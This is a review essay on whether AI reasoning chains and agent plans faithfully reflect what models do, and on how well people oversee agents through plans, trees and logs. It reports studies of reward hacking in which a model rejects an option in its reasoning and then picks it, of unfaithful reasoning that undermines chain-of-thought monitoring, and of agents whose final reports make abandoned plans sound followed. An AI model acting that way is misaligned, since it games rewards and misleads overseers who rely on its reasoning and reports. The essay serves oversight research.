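Reasoning models seem to admit using hints more often than other models do. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites work by Chua and Evans (2025) in which reasoning models mentioned planted hints in 59% of cases and other models in 7%. But the same paper gives reason to doubt that this extends to biases that nobody planted. It compared two models built on the same base, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, on tasks such as judging applicants. Both had racial biases, but only the reinforcement-learning model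 had a gender bias, and only the imitation-trained model favoured a formal writing style. The type of training changed which biases the models had but did not clearly make their stated reasoning more faithful.

Sometimes the text itself shows that the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded option A. Some models later worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. In one case, the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning before choosing it. A person or a simple program can catch this kind of error by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

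### The missing test for search trees

A tree search acts on the evaluator's score, whether or not the stated reason influenced that score. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for mathematical proof search, includes an evaluator that asks a model for a score, extracts the number and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The search uses that number but not any explanation around it.

No published experiment seems to test whether an evaluator's stated reason drives its score in a search tree. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) sorts the usual measures into four groups: solution quality, the resources the search uses, the variety of thoughts and evaluator accuracy. Even an accurate evaluator can give reasons that have nothing to do with its scores.

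A researcher could easily test this in the Game of 24 by replacing the comment that the remaining numbers are too big with one that they look promising, then asking the model to judge the branch again. If the verdict never changed, the comment would be a poor guide to why the model rejected the branch. The explanation also can't have influenced the score if the model writes the score first.

The nearest evidence comes from models that judge summaries. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) kept pairs of summaries the same and changed only the labels showing whether a language model or an older program had written each one. The labels were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. The judges' explanations shifted towards the labels.

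Tapwal and colleagues also found that a longer or more confident style could sway both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. The judges became much more stable when they had to write notes with quotations from the source first, and then score the summaries using only those notes. The thoughts in a search tree also vary in length and confidence, so a tree's evaluator may have the same weakness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, the model that writes the thoughts also rates them from 1 to 7 for persuasiveness, coherence and relevance. The software that runs a tree search could enforce the same note-taking rule on its evaluator.

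### Whether debate loses touch with the evidence

Some researchers who study debate measure how well the reasoning is grounded in evidence instead of how faithful it is. Shin (2026) argues in *The Reasoning Trap* that debating models can keep giving the right answer while their reasons become less grounded in the evidence.

Shin had GPT-4o check 300 scientific claims against evidence from research abstracts. To compute a response's grounding score, a model splits the response into single statements, and software compares each statement with every passage of the evidence. A statement that no passage implies scores zero. Any other statement is scored by its similarity to the passage that implies it. The grounding score is the average of these statement scores.

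| Method | Accuracy | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| One model questioning itself step by step | 54.1% | 0.221 |
| DebateCV, a debate system | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Shin's method, which returns to the evidence for each check | 48.2% | 0.343 |

DebateCV kept 88% of the accuracy of a single answer, a loss of seven percentage points, and its grounding score fell by 43%. The debate therefore made both the answers and the reasons worse. Shin's own method restored the grounding but had the lowest accuracy in the table.

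To explain the drop, Shin uses a theorem from information theory. The *mutual information* I(E; O) is the amount that reading an output O reduces uncertainty about the evidence E. Let O⁰ be the agents' first answers and O¹ their revised ones. If the agents write O¹ using only O⁰, the data-processing inequality gives

I(E; O¹) ≤ I(E; O⁰)

and the same holds for every later round. Suppose an abstract reports a trial with 40 patients and none of the first answers mentions the number. Agents who see only those answers can't recover it in the second round except by guessing. The argument resembles the martingale result for accuracy, since in both cases talking adds nothing new on average.

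The theorem is sound, but it requires each round to depend only on the previous outputs, and this condition often fails in practice. If the abstract stays in the prompt, an agent can go back to it and find the 40 patients. In Bao and colleagues' revision step for ordinary debate, every copy receives the question again in every round, and in a fact-checking task the evidence would often come with the question. Shin agrees that the bound doesn't cover debates that supply the evidence again, but doesn't establish that the debaters in the paper could no longer see the evidence.

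The inequality also doesn't imply that the grounding score must fall. Shin acknowledges that the score is not a direct estimate of mutual information. If a response contains one supported claim and one invented claim, an agent can raise the average by deleting the invented claim, without learning anything new about the evidence.

Some of the paper's own figures suggest that the style of response these methods ask for may matter more than passing text between agents. In another debate system, GPT-4o's responses scored 0.156 in the first round, before the agents had exchanged any arguments, and 0.125 in the fourth, compared with 0.349 for a single answer. Most of the difference was therefore present before the exchange began. The model that questioned itself also scored about as low as the debates.

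Majority voting scored 0.006 mostly because its final output was a verdict of about 30 characters, which contains almost no claims to check. The system would score close to zero even if the agents' reasoning were well grounded, so this score doesn't show that voting destroys reasoning.

There is little outside support for the score. Shin is the paper's only author, and the human raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on a five-point scale for faithfulness was at most 0.018, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two raters worked on both sets of material, and their average ratings moved in opposite directions, by 0.8 and 1.4 points. Shin takes this as evidence that human ratings are an unstable standard, and dropped a planned comparison between the score and human judgments for this reason. The disagreement also leaves no way to confirm that a higher score means better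 reasoning.

The general point is still plausible. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that one search agent answered questions about as well as its rivals but did worse on almost every measure of whether its reasoning matched its searches, answers and retrieved information. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning came from the sources. A debate system can easily reduce the risk that its reasoning departs from the sources by keeping the evidence in every prompt.

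### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that reading chains of thought gives overseers a valuable but fragile way to catch misconduct. They treated tests of faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability. Li and colleagues, who had the jury of models judge security analyses, later argued that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. A monitor can fail on faithful reasoning because the subject is too hard for it, or succeed on unfaithful reasoning because the answer alone reveals the misconduct.

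Their security study was meant to show a monitor failing in a case where there was some evidence that the written reasoning was faithful. Removing an internal signal linked to identifying vulnerabilities changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random signals were removed. This suggests that the signal affects the verdict, but the difference was borderline statistically significant and falls well short of showing that the written reasoning was faithful.

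In another study, researchers added a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, then tested whether a monitor could tell which answers had changed as a result. The monitor got all 22 cases right, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor may not have needed the reasoning. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that controlled the behaviour all failed.

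These studies illustrate the distinction better than they prove it. Li and colleagues propose listing each link that a claim about oversight relies on and marking it as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their own study of expert endorsements, they mark the link from the reasoning to the answer as assumed because they didn't test it by cutting or editing the reasoning.

Stronger evidence comes from training that changes one property and mostly spares the other. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* trained three models to write shorter chains. To measure faithfulness, other models tried to predict each trained model's answer to a related question, first without its chain and then with it. If a₀ and a₁ are their accuracies without and with the chain, the score is

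(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If the chain raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is one third, because that is a third of the possible improvement. Before the training, the three models scored between 30% and 38%. Their chains were informative but left most of the uncertainty in place.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but monitorability was mostly preserved. The models still acknowledged planted influences, such as a user's political views or a claim about what most doctors diagnose, at a similar rate unless training had shortened their reasoning chains very heavily. A model can acknowledge in one sentence that a suggestion affected its answer, but it may need many to explain how it weighs a patient's symptoms. A model trying to hide an influence may leave out the acknowledgment.

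The loss of faithfulness followed a drop in consistency, meaning that a model gave different answers when asked the same question again. Shorter text wasn't the main reason, since one method cut a model's chains by 65% and slightly raised its faithfulness score. Before training, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its chains named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, the chains still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but the answers no longer reliably followed it, and the faithfulness score on that task dropped from 77% to 12%. An overseer who read only the chains would have seen little sign of this change, but asking the same question several times would have revealed it.

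## Do agents carry out the plans they state?

Checking whether an agent followed a plan is easier than checking whether a chain of thought produced an answer, because software can record the agent's actions for comparison with the plan. The comparison still needs care, because an agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, and an agent whose actions match its plan might have acted the same way without one.

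### A plan inside a ReAct loop

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested three models in three conditions. In the first, a ReAct loop worked on the task without a plan. In the second, the model wrote a plan, and the software added it to the same loop's prompt but did not enforce it. In the third, the model chose a kind of plan for the task, and the software sent the task to an executor built for that kind. The choices were a *predefined* plan with fixed steps, a *sequential* plan that can change after each step, a *hierarchical* plan, and a *search*. The search tries up to four competing plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

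The tasks came from ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

For the second condition, a program compared each plan with the agent's actions. A run passed if the program could match every checkable step to an action, in the planned order, even if the agent took extra actions in between. For example, one agent planned to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. It went to the wrong countertop first, which the rule allows. The table shows how many runs passed.

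| Task set | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 was much less likely to follow its longer plans. It followed 73% of its shortest plans, 31% of those with six or seven steps, and 6% of those with more than ten.

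Some of this fall is expected, because one missing step fails the whole run and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that carried out each step with a probability of 0.9 would complete 73% of three-step plans (0.9³) but only 31% of eleven-step plans (0.9¹¹). The observed 6% is far lower, so agents probably also miss individual steps more often when plans are long. They may have run out of actions, since each run allowed only 24, or about two per step for an eleven-step plan. The tasks with long plans were probably also harder.

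The check is also rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71, a score of 0.35 after allowing for chance. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. If the program misses even a few matches, it will understate how often agents follow their plans, especially long ones. The results are good evidence that agents often depart from their plans, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

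### What enforcement adds

Oota and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| Task set | No plan | Plan in a ReAct loop | Enforced, model chooses the kind | Enforced, best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
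| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

Adding a plan to the loop made little difference and lowered success on two of the four task sets. The study's headline gains, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, come from enforcing the kind of plan that worked best on each set. A developer would have to try all four kinds to find out which that was. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, the gains were roughly half as large on ALFWorld and two-thirds as large on SWE-bench Verified.

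Models were poor at choosing which kind of plan to use. Their choices beat using the best single kind for every task in only one of twelve combinations of model and task set. To test whether the choices suited individual tasks, the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks. The real choices scored between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, which is within the range of chance. Letting DeepSeek-V4 think before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score from 72.1% to 65.6%, although showing it eight worked examples then raised the score to 81.2%. An overseer therefore learns very little about a task when a model says it calls for a hierarchical plan.

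Extra computation explains some of the gain from enforcement, but how much depends on the task. A search makes more than three attempts on average, so the researchers gave the plain ReAct loop three attempts and had the same kind of judge pick one. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 44.0% to 52.6%, far below the 91.8% for search. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 60.0%, because all three attempts failed on the other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, three plain attempts reached 41.0%, slightly better than search and not far below the best enforced result, so extra computation could account for much of the gain on software tasks. Hierarchical execution also generally used more tokens than the plain loop, and no test gave the loop the same number of tokens.

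A bigger problem with calling these plans enforced is that the software guarantees only the order of the steps. Oota and colleagues did not run their matching program on the enforced runs because the software's records already show that it issued the steps in order, but those records don't show that the model did what each step said. Several of the executors' prompts describe the step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and include an instruction to ignore it if the task needs something else. These executors hand each step back to a model as text, whereas CaMeL's interpreter runs exact tool calls.

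Plan adherence, a separate measure, is the share of planned steps that the agent completed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 81% of the steps in its hierarchical plans, and the entire plan in 37% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps, of which it completed two, and it completed the entire plan in 0.5% of tasks. Hierarchical plans were still the most successful kind on that task set, so completing the plan can't explain their success. A run could count as a success even if the agent skipped a planned step, such as checking for other code with the same bug.

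### Following a plan that people wrote

The agents in those tests wrote their own plans, but many coding agents get a standard plan from their developers. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, with four models. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives: no plan, no reproduction phase, no validation phase, an added phase for existing tests, an added closing summary, the patch moved before reproduction, and the standard plan repeated every five steps.

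They scored each run on three measures:

- *Phase compliance* is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- *Order compliance* is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- *Phase fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any unplanned kinds of phase that appear.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

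compliance = (phase × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent started writing a test at step 1, before it had looked for the bug. It began navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The plan put navigation before the test, so in plan order the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence has three steps, such as 1, 8 and 10, so three of the four phases are in order, and the overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. The table compares this run with another from the paper and with a made-up third case.

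| Run | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigates and patches, then stops | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Follows the plan and also runs existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The score can mislead, because an agent that skips half the plan still gets 0.63, while one that adds a sensible check loses almost as much as one that starts in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues consider it useful to run existing tests, for example, and found that two of the models often did so unprompted. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent carries out a phase, so a worthless test counts as completing the reproduction phase. But broad phases are much easier to recognise than the steps of a free-form plan, and two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions.

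Agents followed the plan more closely in the runs that fixed the bug, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less closely in its successful runs. It tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were often the most likely to fail.

Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect than comparing successes with failures. Without any plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was largest for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely than the others. A plan can apparently help an agent that only partly follows it.

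Agents also had habitual ways of working when they were given no plan. Devstral-small, a coding model, still mostly navigated, reproduced the bug, patched and validated, in that order, so its close match with the standard plan was weak evidence that it was following the plan. When told to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, it usually kept to its old order. DeepSeek-V3 did go straight from navigation to the patch as instructed, but it often did that without a plan too.

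Plans still had some influence on these habits. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. A plan can therefore change what an agent does, but testing how well it controls the agent requires a plan that differs from what the agent would have done anyway.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, apparently because it stopped catching its own bad patches. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. It wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, but also in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a summary at the end. Those failures seem to come more from the model's fragility than from a bad plan.

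Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models, but it raised compliance with the plan mainly for DeepSeek-V3. Reminders may therefore help by keeping an agent on its task as well as on its plan.

Compliance fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. This comparison used only the 31 problems that at least one model had solved. The problems are also less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, so the drop could reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty.

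A person can also write a plan for a single task, but the agent may not be able to carry it out. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents plans based on steps that experts had marked as essential for each of 104 web tasks. The plans averaged only three steps, yet GPT-5 nano completed all of them in 38.5% of cases. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. One action in six took place outside the website the agent was supposed to use. This looks more like incompetence than disobedience, but an overseer who approved a plan for one website would still want to know if the agent left it.

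### When departing from the plan makes sense

Following the standard plan sometimes made Liu and colleagues' agents fail. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard one. Much of this difference was luck, and after repeated runs with the plan, only 4 to 16 of these bugs per model remained unfixed. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Skipping the reproduction phase would have lowered the agent's compliance score but produced a better patch. The researchers advise developers to use compliance as a warning signal and not to maximise it.

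Unlike a fixed matching rule, a model can judge whether a departure from the plan matters. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, use separate model judges for plan quality and plan adherence, since an agent can faithfully follow a plan that doesn't solve the problem. They cite earlier findings that fixed rules penalise valid runs and that model judges tend to overestimate success. Liu and colleagues object that such judges are expensive and potentially unstable. Both approaches need a visible plan, and Jia and colleagues couldn't score adherence on two of their three datasets because the agents' logs didn't include one.

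Even a sensible change has a cost if someone has approved the original plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) includes this cost in a mathematical model. If a plan has n steps and some of them become impossible, the affected part is

d = (broken steps + steps that depend on them) / n

Suppose an agent plans to find a morning flight, book it, find an evening return and book that. If there is no evening return, the third step fails and the fourth can't be carried out, so d = 2/4. The agent can repair the plan, replan or give up. Any revision also incurs a *stability penalty*, σ, for each unit of difference between the old plan and the new one, because people may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it.

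Paglieri and colleagues' cost of instability covers the harm that frequent replanning does to the agent's own work, while the stability price covers the harm it does to everyone else. Somebody has to set the stability price, and a traveller might reasonably make it high for anything that involves a payment and low for deciding which website to search first.

### What an approved plan tells an overseer

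Agents carry out a stated next action much more reliably than a long plan. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and stated each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. This was an easy test, because the model wrote the decision and the action in the same reply, so nothing could change in between.

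The number of contradictions researchers find depends heavily on how they read the text. When a simple program looked for the decision in the models' free-form reasoning, apparent contradictions rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The program often mistook an option the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. Some of the departures from written plans reported in other studies could be errors of this kind.

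Even when an agent reliably takes the next action it states, that action may not follow from the rule it says it is using. In one poker hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed to justify staying in at 16.7%. It restated its rule to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the required chance by more than five points, but then only called. It misapplied its own rule in 11% of its decisions, almost always by being too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors. An overseer who approves the rule "book the cheapest flight that arrives before noon" may therefore find that the agent books the flight it names, but that a cheaper one also arrives before noon.

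*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) describes agents that operate phones and sometimes ignore or contradict their written reasoning, even within a single step, relying instead on shortcuts they learned in training. It warns that more training can improve their performance while making this problem worse.

There is some evidence that editing a plan changes what an agent does. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's saved plan just after the agent had written it. The agent followed the altered version to the end, probably because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it. The trials were informal and had no success rate, but they suggest that an overseer, or anyone else with access to the file, can redirect an agent by changing its plan early.

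A plan's rating is also a weak predictor of success. On ALFWorld, a judge model rated DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ReAct loop 2.84 out of 3, and the agent completed 48% of the tasks. Its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but the agent completed about 91%. For individual tasks, Oota and colleagues found almost no correlation between a plan's rating and the result.

Unless software enforces the plan, approving it mostly means accepting a general approach. The overseer can reasonably expect the agent to start that way, but shouldn't assume that it will reach the later steps or ask before changing course. If one of those steps is a safety check, the software should prevent the agent from finishing until there is evidence that the check took place, not just a record that the software issued the step.

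An agent's final report is a poor substitute for evidence of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps, and that people were no more likely to intervene when this happened. Perhaps most of the departures were harmless, or perhaps nobody noticed them. The agents' reports were accurate when they had followed their plans, but when they hadn't, the reports made their actions sound closer to the plan than they were. The reports were therefore least accurate in the runs where an overseer most needed to know what had changed.

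## Can people catch and correct errors with plans and reasoning trees?

A plan gives people control only if they notice what is wrong with it. Some researchers have tested whether people notice mistakes in plans and logs. Others have asked people how much control and understanding they felt they had, which doesn't measure whether they catch mistakes and tends to produce more encouraging results.

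### Editing plans and checking actions

In the largest of these studies, He and colleagues had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three tasks came with flawed plans and three with correct ones. The table shows how often the agent reached the right result.

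| Task | Plan | Neither | Checks actions | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Paying off a credit card | flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking a flight | correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Organising a trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
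| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, but involvement clearly helped on two tasks. The currency task called for two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this by splitting the step. People who could only check actions couldn't, because the system didn't let them add a step once the agent had started. In the Japan task the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some of the people who checked its actions caught this.

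Even in these two tasks, most people missed the mistake. At least 87% of those who could edit the currency plan still got the wrong result, as did more than three-quarters of those who could check the agent's actions in the Japan task.

Editing could also do harm. The researchers rated the alarm plan 5 out of 5 before anyone edited it. In the group that could edit the plan but not check actions, the average rating fell to 4.3, and the share of correct results was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that could do neither. Across all six tasks, plans were slightly worse on average when people could edit them.

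The results on trust are probably the most worrying part of the study. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average calibration score was 50% or 51% in every group. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all of them without reading them would also have scored 50%. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one, depending on the task and group. One participant who found planning difficult wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

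People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Their trust was no better calibrated than other participants', so their lower confidence did not help them single out the flawed plans.

Even with a perfect plan, the agent got the task wrong in 235 of 717 cases, mostly by filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid action. He and colleagues conclude that checking actions brings more consistent benefits than editing plans. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5 did. The findings about people may well hold true for longer, since a better model's mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot.

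### Accepting what the agent proposes

People also edit plans for reasons other than fixing errors. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI, seven edited plans to add their own preferences. This gives people real control, but they can add a preference without checking the rest of the plan. One participant, who did not yet have a clear idea of what the system could do, reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans".

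Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) counted how often people changed an agent's steps in *Cocoa*, a document editor for researchers. The agent proposes a plan for answering a question, such as how others have studied a topic. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can also run the plan one step at a time, correct a result such as a list of papers, and revise the later steps before continuing.

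Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on questions from their own projects. Of the 86 steps in their plans, they edited 28 (32.6%) and reassigned 15 (17.4%). Some steps may have been both edited and reassigned, so the researchers left roughly half to two-thirds unchanged.

It is hard to tell from this figure how closely people were checking, since a researcher may leave a step alone because it is good or because they haven't thought about it. The setting matters too. In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, and one said they didn't have time to do any themselves. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out what was new about an idea.

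Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant built on the same agent (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5). With Cocoa, they spent less of the session just looking at results (34%, compared with 54% in the chat) and more of it changing them. But they didn't rate Cocoa's results as significantly more useful, and the study didn't score accuracy. The study is good evidence that people will intervene more when a system makes it easy, but the evidence that this improves the work is weak.

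Commercial assistants have offered similar controls for some time. In 2025, Mozannar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's deep research tool asked clarifying questions before it started and that GitHub's Copilot Workspace let people edit its plan directly. Feng and colleagues add that Google's Deep Research can revise its plan in response to feedback, and that people can take over from OpenAI's Operator to do part of a task themselves.

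Magentic-UI combines these controls. After accepting the plan, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser at any point, and must approve certain actions. Uploading a file, which can't be undone, always requires approval, while scrolling never does. Clicks can have very different effects, so a language model judges whether each one needs approval. If it wrongly judges that a click doesn't, the agent goes ahead without checking with the user.

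Asking for approval more often isn't an easy solution. Half of the participants thought Magentic-UI shouldn't need approval to put something in a shopping cart, although several wanted it to ask before paying. People who have approved many harmless actions may also check later ones less carefully.

### A chain of thought redrawn as a tree

People can also intervene in the reasoning itself. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, present a system called Hippo that displays a model's chain of thought as a tree of topics. It works as follows:

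1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought about the user's question.
2. Another model, GPT-4o, divides the text into topics and subtopics, which become the nodes of the tree.
3. GPT-4o also flags passages where the user could help. If the chain wonders about the user's budget, for example, Hippo stops and asks.
4. The user can edit, add, delete or regenerate nodes.
5. R1 receives the edited text as its own reasoning and writes a new answer.

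The result looks a little like a Tree of Thoughts, but no search took place. The branches are topics that GPT-4o found in text R1 had already written, so they don't show which options R1 compared or why it dropped any of them. Hippo also highlights the nodes that match each sentence of the answer in meaning, but Pang and colleagues say that a match doesn't show that the node caused the sentence.

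Sixteen people each used Hippo for one personal dilemma and a plain, editable version of the chain for another. One of the dilemmas was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Participants then rated both systems out of 7.

| Statement | Plain text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| I could make sense of the topics in the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 |
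| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| I feel confident about my potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| I was fairly cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. They matter because people often ignore reasoning in its usual form. Nine participants said they rarely looked at a model's chain of thought, and two never did. One participant said that in the plain version they knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start. Hippo's questions gave people a place to start, and they seldom edited the tree unless a question prompted them.

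However, this study measured only whether users felt in control, not whether they found errors. According to the abstract, users could "quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations", but a dilemma about ageing parents has no correct answer to check against, and the researchers didn't count the errors people found. They also say that they didn't systematically analyse how the model responded to edits. Somov and colleagues found that models' answers often don't reflect changes to their written reasoning, so a user could correct a node and feel in control while the answer stayed much the same.

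Results on caution were also mixed, with seven people saying they were more cautious about the final answer with Hippo and seven saying they were less so. One of the less cautious explained that after working on the reasoning, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback". That trust may be sensible for a personal decision, where the user's own priorities should count, but it would be risky for a factual question if the user's feedback was wrong.

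### Checking finished work

Many people want to do something else while an agent works and check the result later, using only the agent's record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first used the same three tasks as the Magentic-UI study and apparently the same sessions, so it isn't separate evidence, but it reports what people missed.

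One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right figure. In a task about ordering a pizza, the log listed three items in the cart, and a participant believed it even though the browser showed two.

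People checked the agent's work using the text log, screenshots, code and the live view of the browser, and two asked the agent to verify its own work. But many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the log only when something seemed off. They would have no reason to open it if the agent made up a ticket price that looked about right. Some people saw a problem and carried on anyway. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website.

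Participants also found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
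| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart is the closest of these to a plan or a tree, and people caught the fewest errors with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent carried out each one properly, and it may discourage people from checking. The comparison is only suggestive, because each summary was tested on a different set of just three tasks.

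For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It showed each requirement for the answer with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family weren't local residents. Each item linked to the relevant part of the full log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

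They gave the correct verdict 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The redesign therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

It did seem to help them catch errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Both estimates are very uncertain with so few people. The ticks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick.

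A record of what the agent did also can't show everything it should have done. Every participant in the third study thought at least once that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, but they had no easy way to check. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". A search tree similarly leaves out the steps the model never proposed.

### Separate logs for separate agents

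Magentic-UI has several agents but shows their work in one log. In other systems, each agent has its own context and record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, argues that this separation makes oversight harder even when a person can read every message. The planning and discussion behind a decision take place in different contexts, so "no single log captures the full reasoning chain in one place". Commercial coding assistants already start parallel worker agents for parts of a job, but the companies the researchers consulted rarely connected agents across business functions.

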